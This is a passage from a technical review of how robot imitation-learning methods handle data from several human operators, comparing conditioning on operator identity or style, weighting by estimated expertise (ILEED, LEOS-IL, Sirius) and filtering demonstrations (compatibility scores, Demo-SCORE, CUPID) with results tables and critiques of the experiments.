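Engineers can label the qualities they care about instead of naming the operator, who has both good and bad habits. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) did this at Physical Intelligence in *π0.7*, using training data that included demonstrations, human interventions and the robot's own attempts. Each prompt includes the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment. In training they drop all these labels from 15% of examples and each one separately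 from another 5%. At deployment they always prompt for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed matching the fastest 15% of episodes for the task.

Researchers tested the labels on demonstrations of laundry folding. They ranked the data by quality and speed, then trained policies on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and all of it, with and without labels. Adding the weaker data could make the policy worse without labels, but with them it kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell.

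With this approach, the laboratory doesn't have to pick a person to imitate, and a newcomer's good episodes count as good from the first day. But annotators have to grade the data, and two operators who steer around a bottle on different sides may both earn a 5, so the conflict between their routes remains. Labels for whole episodes also provide little information about individual corrections, because an episode that ends well can contain a clumsy rescue or a neat one. Of the three labels, only the one for mistakes applies to segments.

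### Inferring a style from behaviour

A log may lack names, or one person's habits may change from day to day. Some methods therefore learn a short list of numbers, a style vector, from the behaviour itself. Paleja and Gombolay (2019), in *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, give each person p a vector ω_p and feed it to the network along with the situation. Training adjusts the network's weights θ and the vectors together to reduce the prediction error L:

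θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

ω_p ← ω_p − η′ ∂L/∂ω_p

where η and η′ set the size of each adjustment. When a new person arrives, the weights stay fixed and only that person's vector changes. Predictions can be very poor until the vector settles, so their system relies on an ordinary network first and switches over once the vector has almost stopped moving.

*Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) tested style vectors on recordings of people playing the computer game StarCraft II. The table shows each method's error in predicting the players' actions, relative to that of a plain network trained on all the players' data.

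| Method | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Separate networks for three groups of similar games | 161.6% |
| Plain network with a style vector | 101.6% |
| Network with memory | 98.9% |
| Network with memory and a style vector | 87.2% |

Splitting the data was by far the worst choice, which fits the single-operator policy's poor performance in the T-shirt trial. The style vector helped only when combined with memory. These figures measure how well the networks predicted moves, not how well they would have played, and the experiment used no robot.

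*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) applies style vectors to corrective labels. In its study, 34 people watched the same 12 recordings of a simulated car going off course and turned a steering wheel as they thought the car should. As in the original DAgger, their steering did not affect the car. A path planner supplied the correct steering at each moment, and the network learned to predict the difference between that and the person's label. On a recording held out from training, correcting the labels by the predicted difference brought them 63% closer to the planner's. The style vectors correlated with whether people steered too much or too little (−0.69) and too early or too late (0.70).

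A policy told which operator produced the data learns that operator's faults along with everything else. Schrum and colleagues instead try to remove the faults from the labels, so that everyone's labels could be pooled with less conflict. But their method needs calibration recordings with a known correct answer and assumes there is only one, so it would treat a legitimate alternative route as an error. Participants also labelled whole recordings and never decided when to take over. The study did not train a policy on the improved labels.

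*TacStyle* (2026) describes a robot that wipes and folds in a style the user chooses at deployment. The method encodes each recording as a position on a scale of styles, and a language model picks a position based on the user's request. The robot matched requested styles about as well as the best policies that took the words directly as input. Those policies needed labels for every style, while the robot had labels only for the two extremes.

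However, an inferred vector may not contain any style. ACT, a widely used policy that predicts chunks of actions, has a "style variable" z. In training, an encoder derives z from the recorded chunk and passes it to the network that must reproduce the chunk. At deployment there is no recorded chunk, so ACT sets z to zero. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, reported that removing the encoder cut the success rate from 35.3% to 2% when the policy was trained on human demonstrations.

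Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, could not reproduce that drop. Across ten pairs of training runs, success was 3.3 points higher with the encoder, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to +13.6. Kang also found that z did little to help the network reconstruct the demonstrations. The training objective explains why:

L = average error + 10 · KL

The KL term roughly measures how much information z carries, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average error in the trained models was about 0.09. Even if z, the style variable, removed all of this error, the gain would offset the penalty on at most 0.009 nats of information, so training pushes z towards carrying none. An operator's name in the prompt has no such penalty, although a network can still fail to use it.

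### Labelling who was in control

The labels so far distinguish people or styles. A log of corrections also mixes human actions with the robot's own, and *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) labels only whether the person or the robot was in control. Its system, TIDE, retrains the policy while a person supervises it. TIDE labels each 50-step chunk of actions "human" if the person was in control throughout and "policy" if the robot was, and it discards chunks that contain both. It labels all earlier demonstrations "human". At deployment, TIDE always prompts the policy with "human".

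Labelling each chunk as human or policy lets training use the robot's own actions without treating them as the behaviour to imitate. If an operator lets the gripper drift for several seconds, those chunks are labelled as policy, and asking for human behaviour should steer the robot away from them.

Gu and colleagues tested the labels on a task in which the robot picks up a screwdriver bit and inserts it into a holder. They ran 20 trials of each version without human help, and each trial had two milestones. The full method reached 32 of the 40 milestones (80.0%), compared with 26 (65.0%) without the labels and 27 (67.5%) using only the human chunks from the supervised episodes. A difference of five or six is again small enough to be chance, especially since the milestones in a trial aren't independent, as the robot can't insert a bit it failed to pick up.

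The label does not distinguish between operators, so the "human" mode is still an average of everyone who supervised. The rule about mixed chunks also determines whose corrections enter that average. A correction of n steps contains n − 49 entirely human chunks. At TIDE's 30 steps per second, a 1.5-second correction contributes none, a 2-second correction contributes 11 and a 5-second correction contributes 101. The training data could therefore consist mostly of long corrections from permissive operators and leave out cautious operators who make only brief ones.

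A correction log should probably combine identity labels with labels showing whether the person or the robot was in control at each step. An operator's name attached to a whole episode would also cover the robot's own actions, so a policy told to act like a permissive operator would partly reproduce the drift that this person tolerated. The T-shirt trial avoided the problem because people performed every step of its demonstrations.

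### Choosing, covering and adding operators

When a policis told which operator produced the data, someone must still choose which operator the robot should imitate. Allshire and colleagues chose the person with the most data, who also folded well. Testing every name properly takes many trials, and small tests would mislead. Suppose a laboratory has 20 operators, and the policy's true success rate is 60% whichever name it is given. If the laboratory tries each name ten times, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed eight or more times. The best choice may also vary within a task, with one person better at the approach and another at the rescue. Engineers could change the name partway through, but the two operators' strategies may not fit together.

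The chosen operator may also have little or no data where the robot needs it. This was less of a problem in the T-shirt trial, where everyone started with a crumpled shirt and so covered similar situations. In the earlier example of corrections, the cautious operator had recorded one rescue from contact with the rim and the permissive operator 40. A policy prompted with the cautious operator's name would have almost nothing to copy at the rim. It might use the permissive operator's rescues, slow them down to suit the cautious style or do something neither person would do. The data cannot show which, because almost all the rescues at the rim carry the permissive operator's name. Dropping the name in such situations would at least return the robot to the merged behaviour, but none of these trials tested that.

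New operators are easier to add with style vectors than with names. Engineers must retrain the policy on a new person's data before that person's name is useful, whereas a style vector can be fitted from a short set of calibration tasks without changing the network. Schrum and colleagues propose starting from the average of the existing vectors, so that the first guess represents a typical operator. For corrections, the calibration would also have to include live takeovers, since labels on a fixed recording do not show when a person would step in. It would have to be repeated as operators improve. Allshire and colleagues discarded the earlier half of each operator's work because of such improvement, and a name that covers a person's whole career combines their novice and expert data.

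## Trials of weighting operators by estimated expertise

With operator conditioning, someone must still decide which operator the robot should imitate. Operator weighting avoids that decision by training a single policy with some operators' data weighted more heavily. A laboratory could base the weights on skill tests, but researchers have also tried to estimate them from the recordings alone.

### How ILEED estimates expertise

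*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* presents ILEED, a method from 2022 that trains on merged demonstrations. Each demonstration carries its operator's identity but no rating of its quality. ILEED learns a policy, a short list of numbers (a vector) for each state and another vector for each operator. The numbers in the state vector f(s) represent how much various skills matter in state s, and those in the operator vector ω_i represent how good operator i is at them. Operator i's expertise in state s is

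ρ_i(s) = σ( f(s) · ω_i )

The inner product f(s) · ω_i multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Because this value depends on s, an operator can be expert at grasping a nut but poor at fitting it over a rod.

ILEED then assumes that an operator choosing among |A| possible actions behaves as follows:

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

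Here π is the good policy that training is meant to recover. An operator with an expertise of 1 follows it exactly, and one with an expertise of 0 picks actions at random. For continuous robot motion, π is a mixture of bell curves, and the model divides the width of each curve by the operator's expertise, ρ_i(s), so the actions of less expert operators scatter more widely around the same centres.

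Training looks for the policy and vectors that make the recorded actions most likely, by maximising

(1 / |D|) Σ_i Σ_(s,a)∈D_i log π_i(a | s)

where D_i is the data from operator i and |D| is the total number of recorded steps. The program takes a batch of steps, computes each operator's expertise, predicts each operator's action, and adjusts the policy and both sets of vectors together to improve the predictions. At deployment the robot runs π, without the noise.

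Differentiating the likelihood shows why this amounts to weighting. Each recorded action influences the policy as it would in behaviour cloning, multiplied by

ρ_i π / (ρ_i π + (1 − ρ_i) / |A|)

This factor is the estimated probability that the operator chose the action through skill rather than at random. It is 1 for a perfect expert and smaller for everyone else, especially when the action is unlikely under the current policy.

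The paper includes a small example with three states, three actions and two operators. State 1 requires one skill, state 3 requires another, and state 2 requires both. The table gives the percentage of the time each action is chosen.

| State | Good policy | Operator A | Operator B | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 2 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 |
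| 3 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 20 / 20 / 60 |

Behaviour cloning averages the operators, while ILEED can recover the good policy in all three states. ILEED gives operator B an expertise of 0.14 in state 1, which reproduces B's behaviour there (0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 33% ≈ 40%). A step in that state has a weight of 0.29 when B chooses the first action and 0.05 when B chooses one of the others.

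State 1 alone is not enough to find this answer, because the same frequencies would arise if the good policy always chose the first action and the operators' expertise was 0.7 and 0.1. State 2 rules out this alternative. Neither operator ever chooses the first action there, so neither can be acting at random, and each must be very good at one of the two skills. Since A is the better operator in state 1, A's strong skill must be the one used there. The proof that ILEED can recover the good policy relies on overlaps of this kind and assumes that the state vectors are known.

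### Tests on grid worlds, chess and robomimic

ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7% in final reward. Many of those settings were in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and used simulated demonstrators that mixed a trained policy with random actions. These demonstrators were therefore noisy versions of one good policy, which matches ILEED's assumption.

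In a world with moving obstacles and a maximum reward of 1, ILEED scored 0.91 and behaviour cloning 0.18 when one demonstrator was almost perfect and nine acted almost at random. But when all ten demonstrators followed the good policy 99% of the time, ILEED still scored 0.94 and behaviour cloning only 0.63. There was almost no bad data to discount in that case, so some of ILEED's advantage must have had another cause, perhaps how the methods trained their very small networks.

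A harder test joined three worlds and used three demonstrators, each an expert in one world. The table shows how the average reward varied with how often demonstrators chose good actions outside their speciality.

| Method | 1% good actions | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single demonstrator | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| ILEED, one expertise value per demonstrator | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
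| ILEED, expertise varying by state | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators had different strengths, ILEED combined their demonstrations into a policy that performed better than any one of them. Only this experiment let expertise vary by state. In the others, letting it vary brought no improvement, so the researchers gave each demonstrator a single expertise value.

The chess test used endgames from an online database and grouped the players into five bands by rating. From the weakest band to the strongest, ILEED's expertise estimates were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. This order matches the ratings, although the top two estimates are almost identical. Each band pooled a fifth of the data, so the result does not show that ILEED can rank individuals from a few dozen demonstrations each.

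The only robot task was robomimic's Square, where the researchers added ILEED to BC-RNN, the policy with memory that did best in the 2021 benchmark. The table gives the 2022 success rates.

| Operators in the dataset | BC-RNN | With ILEED | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay pair | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better pair | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
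| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |

The average gain was 4.8 points, but it was largest where the operators had similar skill and disappeared when all six were merged. If ILEED helped mainly by discounting weak operators, it should have helped most where skill differed most. The pattern could be chance, since each figure averages only three training runs, and the two people in a pair may differ more than their shared label suggests. Still, these results do not show that estimated expertise helps a robot learn from operators of very different skill.

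### A successor that continues online

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that people's mistakes are usually not random. Someone who is bad at one part of a task tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of steps from one good policy and one poor policy, both shared by all demonstrators. A demonstrator's expertise α_i is the fraction of their steps that come from the good policy.

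To find the good steps, LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose one demonstrator follows the good policy 90% of the time and another 10%, and both supply equal amounts of data. A good step then has a 90% chance of coming from the first, so evidence about who produced a step also helps indicate its quality. LEOS-IL converts the classifier's output into a score for each step, re-estimates each α_i as the share of steps scoring above one half, and repeats. If the estimates end up almost identical, it starts again from new random values.

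This procedure can separate two kinds of behaviour but cannot determine which is better. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check five steps and swaps the labels if most are reversed. It then trains a new policy online in the environment by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, while further training refines the score.

The researchers simulated all the demonstrators by mixing steps from an early and a final version of a policy trained to move a simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant". They tested a wide range of expertise (0.1 to 0.9) and a narrow one (0.05 to 0.15). The table shows the average error of the estimates for the ant.

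| Demonstrators | Error, wide range | Error, narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.023 |

The estimates were almost perfect in the wide range. In the narrow range they were in the right order but too high. With two demonstrators, for example, the method estimated true values of 0.05 and 0.15 as 0.19 and 0.29. Every step in the data came from one of two policies, exactly as the method assumes, so errors would probably be larger with human operators.

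The online stage corrected many of the mistakes. With six demonstrators in the narrow range, the share of ant steps labelled good by LEOS-IL that were actually good rose from 52% to 98%. In the wide range, the final policy earned a reward of 6,085 for the ant, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for behaviour cloning. Online practice alone does not explain the gap, because the other methods that used it without a clean dataset reached at most 1,744.

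The comparison is still biased toward LEOS-IL. Pan and colleagues averaged the last five saved versions of each policy. On a swimming task, LEOS-IL averaged 305 and ILEED 17, but ILEED's best saved version scored 345. The researchers also supplied LEOS-IL with the share of good data, which a laboratory would not know. For the ant in the narrow range, setting this share to 15% instead of the true 10% cut the reward from 5,932 to 3,663. The online stage also requires millions of practice steps, which are easier to run in a simulator than on a robot that can break things.

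### Weighting by the kind of step

Sirius, the system from Liu and colleagues, does not estimate anyone's expertise. It weights a step by its kind c, using

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is that kind's share of the log and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. The table applies the system's rules to an invented log of 10,000 steps.

| Kind of step | Steps | Share of log | Share in training | Weight per step |
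|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Correction | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot action just before a takeover | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot action | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues tested their method on two simulated and two real tasks. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than with the leading earlier methods, which included IWR. IWR also gives corrections extra weight, but it groups demonstrations with the robot's own actions. In simulation, success peaked when corrections had half the total weight, and removing any of the special weights reduced it. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials of each policy. None of the experiments combined corrections from several people.

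With several operators, the effect of the fixed 15-step window depends on when each of them takes over. Suppose the robot starts to drift at step 100:

| Takeover | Good steps discarded | Drift steps discarded | Drift steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 108 (after about 1 second) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Step 115 (after 2 seconds) | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Step 138 (after about 5 seconds) | 0 | 15 | 23 |

The permissive operator's late takeover leaves 23 steps of drift in the training set. Adding a cautious operator's episodes does not cancel them, because Sirius deletes the steps that the cautious operator objected to and does not count them against the robot. The start of the drift then appears only in the permissive operator's episodes, where it looks acceptable. The cautious operator's corrections pull the policy the other way, with 11 times as much weight per step, but only from the point where the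 cautious operator takes over.

The way Sirius discards data can also favour some operators. Liu and colleagues limited its memory to 500 episodes and found that discarding those with the least intervention worked at least as well as keeping everything. In a merged log, this rule would first remove episodes from operators who let the robot recover by itself. The stored data would increasingly come from cautious operators, even if nobody intended to give them more weight.

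### Style can look like lack of skill

ILEED and LEOS-IL both assume that there is one good way to act and that operators differ in how often they depart from it. Two operators with consistent but different intervention thresholds do not fit this assumption, because neither one's behavior is a noisy version of the other's.

An older model that inspired ILEED did allow for thresholds. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who label photographs, for example by saying whether one contains a duck. In their model, annotator j says yes to an image with features x with probability

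Φ( (w_j · x − τ_j) / σ_j )

where w_j describes which features the annotator pays attention to, σ_j is the noise in his or her perception, and τ_j is a threshold for saying yes. This is signal detection theory again, with competence and threshold as separate quantities. ILEED keeps an inner product but has no threshold.

Weighting people by estimated competence can be less accurate than treating them all equally if the model leaves out the threshold. Welinder and colleagues asked 40 people per image whether 240 photographs showed a duck. Some people also counted grebes, which look similar, and others counted geese as well. A simple majority vote was right for 68.3% of the images. A model that estimated competence but not thresholds was right for only 60.4%, and the full model for 75.4%.

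The same thing could happen with takeovers. Suppose a laboratory applied ILEED's formula to the decision itself, with two possible actions: take over or leave the robot alone. Two permissive operators take over in 10% of visits to a risky state, and one cautious operator takes over in 80%. Each visits the state equally often. In ILEED's formula, lower expertise can only move an operator towards a 50% takeover rate, so no single policy explains both styles. These are the best fits for each side:

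| Good policy in this state | Permissive operators' expertise | Cautious operator's expertise | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over in 10% of visits | 1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Take over in 80% of visits | 0 | 1 | −0.63 |

The first fit is better, so ILEED would rate the cautious operator as having no expertise, even if that operator took over every time. If the state really is dangerous, training would give no weight to the only operator who reliably prevents the accident.

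Training only on corrections can reverse the ratings, because each step has equal weight in the likelihood and operators who correct more often therefore have more influence. If each operator visits the state 100 times, the cautious operator supplies 80 corrections and the permissive ones 10 each. If the cautious operator slows the robot to 2 cm/s and the others slow it to 4 cm/s, with a spread of 0.5 cm/s around each speed, the best fit is a policy that moves at 2 cm/s, and the permissive operators get an expertise of about 0.24. With a spread of only 0.1 cm/s, the best fit has a separate peak at each speed and gives all three operators full expertise, which is the same as ordinary merging. The rating does not depend on whose corrections worked in any of these cases.

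LEOS-IL can represent steady differences between operators, but it would rate one style as good and the other as poor. Which style it favored would depend on the expert's five answers, and a cautious expert might well answer differently from a permissive one. Corrections raise another problem because the classifier's input includes the state as well as the action. In the earlier example, 98% of the corrections made after the gripper touched the cup's rim came from the permissive operator. The classifier could identify that operator from the contact alone, so a rescue's score might reflect the operator's general rating instead of the quality of the rescue.

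### What further information could add

The recordings alone may not contain the answer. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, analyse people who estimate quantities such as prices. In their basic model, each answer is

x_ij = μ_i + b_j + noise

where μ_i is the true value of item i and b_j is person j's constant bias. Raising everyone's bias by one and lowering every true value by one produces exactly the same answers. Comparing people therefore shows that one is biased relative to another, but not which of them is right.

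One solution is to include some items with known answers. If a person can answer 100 items and is scored only on the known ones, theory suggests including about 10 known items, or 15 if the scoring must also estimate how consistent the person is. Methods that also learn from the other items need fewer known ones, but can do badly when their model of people is wrong. The principle applies to robots, although the numbers do not carry over directly.

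For takeovers, the equivalent is a set of reference episodes in which engineers know what the robot would have done without help. Every operator would watch the same episodes, including many that end well. The shares of dangerous and safe episodes in which an operator would step in give separate estimates of that operator's sensitivity and threshold. The cautious and permissive operators in the earlier signal detection example had the same sensitivity, 2.17, so a laboratory that weighted by sensitivity would give them equal weight. With 50 dangerous and 50 safe episodes, the standard error would be about 0.35 for each operator's sensitivity and 0.18 for each threshold. That is precise enough to distinguish these two operators' thresholds, but detecting smaller differences in sensitivity would take more episodes.

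Outcome data would help to judge the corrections themselves. When two people correct the robot from the same state, they differ in skill if only one regularly succeeds, and in style if both succeed by different routes. In an ordinary log they seldom start from the same state, so comparing raw success rates would penalise permissive operators for taking on harder rescues. A log also cannot show whether the robot would have recovered if a cautious operator had waited. A simulator can test this by restoring the moment of takeover and letting the robot continue. The laboratory still has to decide how many needless takeovers to accept to prevent one spilled cup.

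A laboratory could also fix one trusted operator's expertise at 1 and estimate everyone else's relative to it. That would stop a majority of weaker operators from defining what counts as good, but the estimates would reflect the trusted operator's habits as well as skill. It may be safer to ask several experts with different thresholds which actions are unacceptable, and to lower an operator's weight only for actions that all the experts reject.

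## Trials of filtering out operators and episodes

Filtering discards some of the operators' data before training, whereas weighting uses all of it. Researchers have filtered by agreement with existing data, by human judgements of quality and by how well the trained policy performs, and these criteria often select different data. Most of the tests used full demonstrations rather than corrections. Some of the filters would mainly discard corrections from cautious operators, and others would mainly discard those from permissive operators.

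### Agreement with existing data

A laboratory with a working policy can check whether a newcomer's data fit it. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, score this compatibility at every recorded step. They first train five networks on one base operator's demonstrations. If the five predict nearly the same action in a state, the state is familiar, and if their predictions scatter, it is new. The compatibility of action a in state s is

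M(s, a) = 1 − min( ‖π_base(s) − a‖² / λ, 1 ) if s is familiar, and 1 if s is new

where π_base is the base policy and λ is the squared difference at which an action counts as completely incompatible. The measure accepts anything a newcomer does in new states, where the policy needs instruction. In familiar states it penalises departures from the base operator's habits.

The researchers added one person's demonstrations at a time to the base operator's, with and without removing incompatible steps. On robomimic's Square task, they combined 50 base demonstrations with 50 from each of the four more efficient operators in turn. On a second task, placing a hammer in a drawer, they combined 25 base demonstrations with five from each of four other people in turn. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

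| Added data | Square, unfiltered | Square, filtered | Hammer, unfiltered | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | – | 24.7% | – |
| Operator 1 | 54.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 39.7% |
| Operator 2 | 40.3% | 42.0% | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| Operator 3 | 37.3% | 42.7% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Operator 4 | 27.3% | 37.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

On Square, the largest gain came from adding more demonstrations from Operator 1, who was also the base operator. Filtering helped with all four operators on that task. On the hammer task, it did little for operators 3 and 4, and the policy still performed far worse with their filtered demonstrations than with none of their data.

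Adding memory to the policy did not resolve the conflict, although memory had helped in the robomimic benchmark. A recurrent version of the policy scored 30.7% on Square with the base data and about 10% after the researchers added data from Operator 2, 3 or 4. Their network predicted a single action, while the benchmark's could represent several.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried to collect compatible data from the start. Their interface shows a new user five runs in the base operator's style, then displays a green or red light during each demonstration. If more than 5% of the steps are incompatible, it rejects the demonstration, replays the three worst stretches and shows how the base operator handled similar states.

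In a simulated task of fitting a round nut over a peg, 16 people, half of whom were coached, each recorded 10 demonstrations. The base policy succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding an uncoached person's demonstrations lowered this to 9.6% on average, and adding a coached person's raised it to 15.7%. The gap between the two groups is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03 by a t-test on the individual results). Filtering the uncoached demonstrations afterwards raised success only to 9.7%.

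The effect was larger on a real arm that slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base policy succeeded 60% of the time. Five uncoached demonstrations from a single new user reduced that to an average of 30% across four users, while five coached ones raised it to 85%. But everyone recorded the uncoached demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The base operator records first, and the method treats that person's style as correct, which the researchers call their biggest assumption. If the base operator pours the cereal before the milk, the interface will steer everyone else towards doing the same, even if a later operator has a better method.

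### Judged quality

Someone can instead label a sample of demonstrations as good, okay or bad and train a program to grade the rest. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, do this in four steps:

1. They cut the labelled demonstrations into short segments and mark each moment with its position in the task, because the same motion may be sensible at the start and a mistake near the end.
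2. An encoder learns to place segments of similar quality close together. It also learns that some parts, such as the final placement of the nut, look alike whatever the quality of the demonstration.
3. A quality critic sees pairs of segments, one from a better demonstration and one from a worse one, and learns to score the better one higher.
4. For a new demonstration, the program scores a sample of segments and counts how many fall in the range typical of good work. The demonstrations with the highest counts go into the training set.

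The main test used full Square demonstrations from all six robomimic operators, with half of the demonstrations labelled. When the unlabelled half came from the same people, the method found 43 of the 50 good demonstrations. A policy trained on these and 50 labelled good ones succeeded 66% of the time, the same as with perfect selection. The success rate was 54% with ILEED and 44% with random selection.

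In a harder test, the labels covered three operators and the program graded demonstrations from the other three. It chose 50 demonstrations, 39 of them good, and the resulting policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random selection, 38% for Gandhi and colleagues' method and 46% for perfect selection. But robomimic labels operators rather than individual demonstrations, and each group of three had one person at each skill level, so all 50 good demonstrations in the graded group came from one person. The policy may have benefited as much from that person's consistent style as from their skill.

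These tests also held the number of demonstrations fixed, so they show which ones to keep if a laboratory can keep only some. But in the 2021 benchmark, training on all 300 demonstrations worked better than training only on those from the better pair of operators.

*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) presents DemInf, which estimates the quality of demonstrations without labels. It scores each demonstration by how much information its states and actions share. The score is high when the actions vary over the task but follow predictably from the state. The paper's tests included demonstrations by novices, which human experts had graded from 0 to 3.

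### The robot's own successes and failures

A demonstration can succeed when a person performs it and still be a poor example for a robot to learn from. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), one demonstrated strategy was to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, where it easily slips. The paper's method, Demo-SCORE, looks for such strategies by having the robot try them.

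Engineers first train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at intervals. They run each copy and record which attempts succeed. For every copy but the last, a small classifier learns to predict from a single state whether the attempt it came from succeeded. The engineers keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last copy's attempts, which guards against one that has memorised a particular set of runs. They then score each demonstration by its average predicted success,

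q̄ = (1/T) Σ_t q(success | s_t)

where T is the number of steps and q is the classifier's prediction. Demonstrations that score above the classifier's average on its own training runs stay in the dataset, and a new policy trains on those.

On a simulated square-peg task, Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with those of scripted programs that grasped the nut differently. Filtering the demonstrations raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%. Keeping all the demonstrations and adding the robot's own successful attempts gave 88.2%. Training the classifier on just ten runs per saved copy lowered success only slightly, to 92.0%, but omitting the check on the last copy lowered it to 88.5%.

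Filtering produced an average gain of almost 30 percentage points on four real tasks. In the task of picking a strawberry from a crowded plate, the method tended to discard approaches from above and keep those from the side. A fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, combined 124 crowdsourced demonstrations with 100 from experts. The policy trained on all the data never completed this task, while the one trained on filtered data succeeded 20% of the time.

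Scripted strategies are easier to tell apart than those of human operators, though. Demo-SCORE was relatively ineffective when another group tried it on robomimic's multi-operator data, because successful and failed attempts passed through similar states.

### Tracing success to individual demonstrations

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a policy's success would change if training gave one demonstration slightly more weight. Retraining without each demonstration in turn would give similar information but require a great deal of computation. CUPID instead makes its estimates from one trained policy and a set of test runs.

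The first step is to run the policy m times and give each run a return R of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The program then compares every step (s′, a′) of each run with every step (s, a) of each demonstration, and estimates how much extra weight on the demonstration step would have raised the probability of the action the robot took:

I = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ℓ is the training loss on the demonstration step, ∇ gives the direction in which each quantity changes as the network's weights change, and C describes the curvature of the total loss. Roughly, −C⁻¹∇ℓ is how the network's weights would shift in response to the extra emphasis, and the rest of the formula converts that shift into a change in the robot's action. The score of a demonstration ξ adds up these influences, counting them positively in successful runs and negatively in failures:

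Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σ_runs (R / T) Σ_(s′,a′) Σ_(s,a)∈ξ I

where T is the number of steps, assumed to be the same for every run. If emphasising a demonstration would make the robot's actions more likely mainly in runs that failed, the score is negative. Engineers then remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain. For policies that refine noise into actions, the program has to approximate the probabilities, and it compresses the gradients to keep the calculation manageable.

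The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on Lift and Square, but took 50 to 100 on Transport, the two-armed task.

### Why the filters disagree

Agia and colleagues compared the criteria on full demonstrations from robomimic's operators. DemInf kept the demonstrations with the best human labels, but policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected did as well or better. Using the labels directly to discard the worst demonstrations first consistently lowered success on two of the three tasks.

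On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, which fits Guo and colleagues' results. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough. Filtering clearly improved the policy only on Transport. The researchers suggest that filtering helps most on complex tasks that need precision, though three tasks are too few to establish that.

Measuring quality still helps when the data vary mainly in quality. Averaging CUPID's score with a quality measure gave the best policies on robomimic, beating selection by human label in three of five settings. The combined score also helped a real arm learn to tie a figure-eight knot from 160 demonstrations of four quality levels.

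Two other experiments on the same arm show how quality measures can mislead. In one, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf, and the dataset contained 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up and repositioning it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after filtering or selecting data by its scores, the policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. The pick-up demonstrations scored lower on the quality measures because their motion was more variable. Filtering by those measures removed both kinds of demonstration at similar rates, and the policy kept sliding the box. Demo-SCORE could not be run because it needs some successes to learn from, and the original policy had none.

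In the other experiment, the robot pulled a book from a shelf. It should have pulled upwards when another book lay on top, but most demonstrations against a white background showed a horizontal pull, so the policy associated white with pulling horizontally. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After CUPID removed half the data, mainly horizontal pulls against white, the success rate rose to 84%. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present in all of them. The quality measures scored the smoother horizontal pull higher, and filtering with them made almost no difference.

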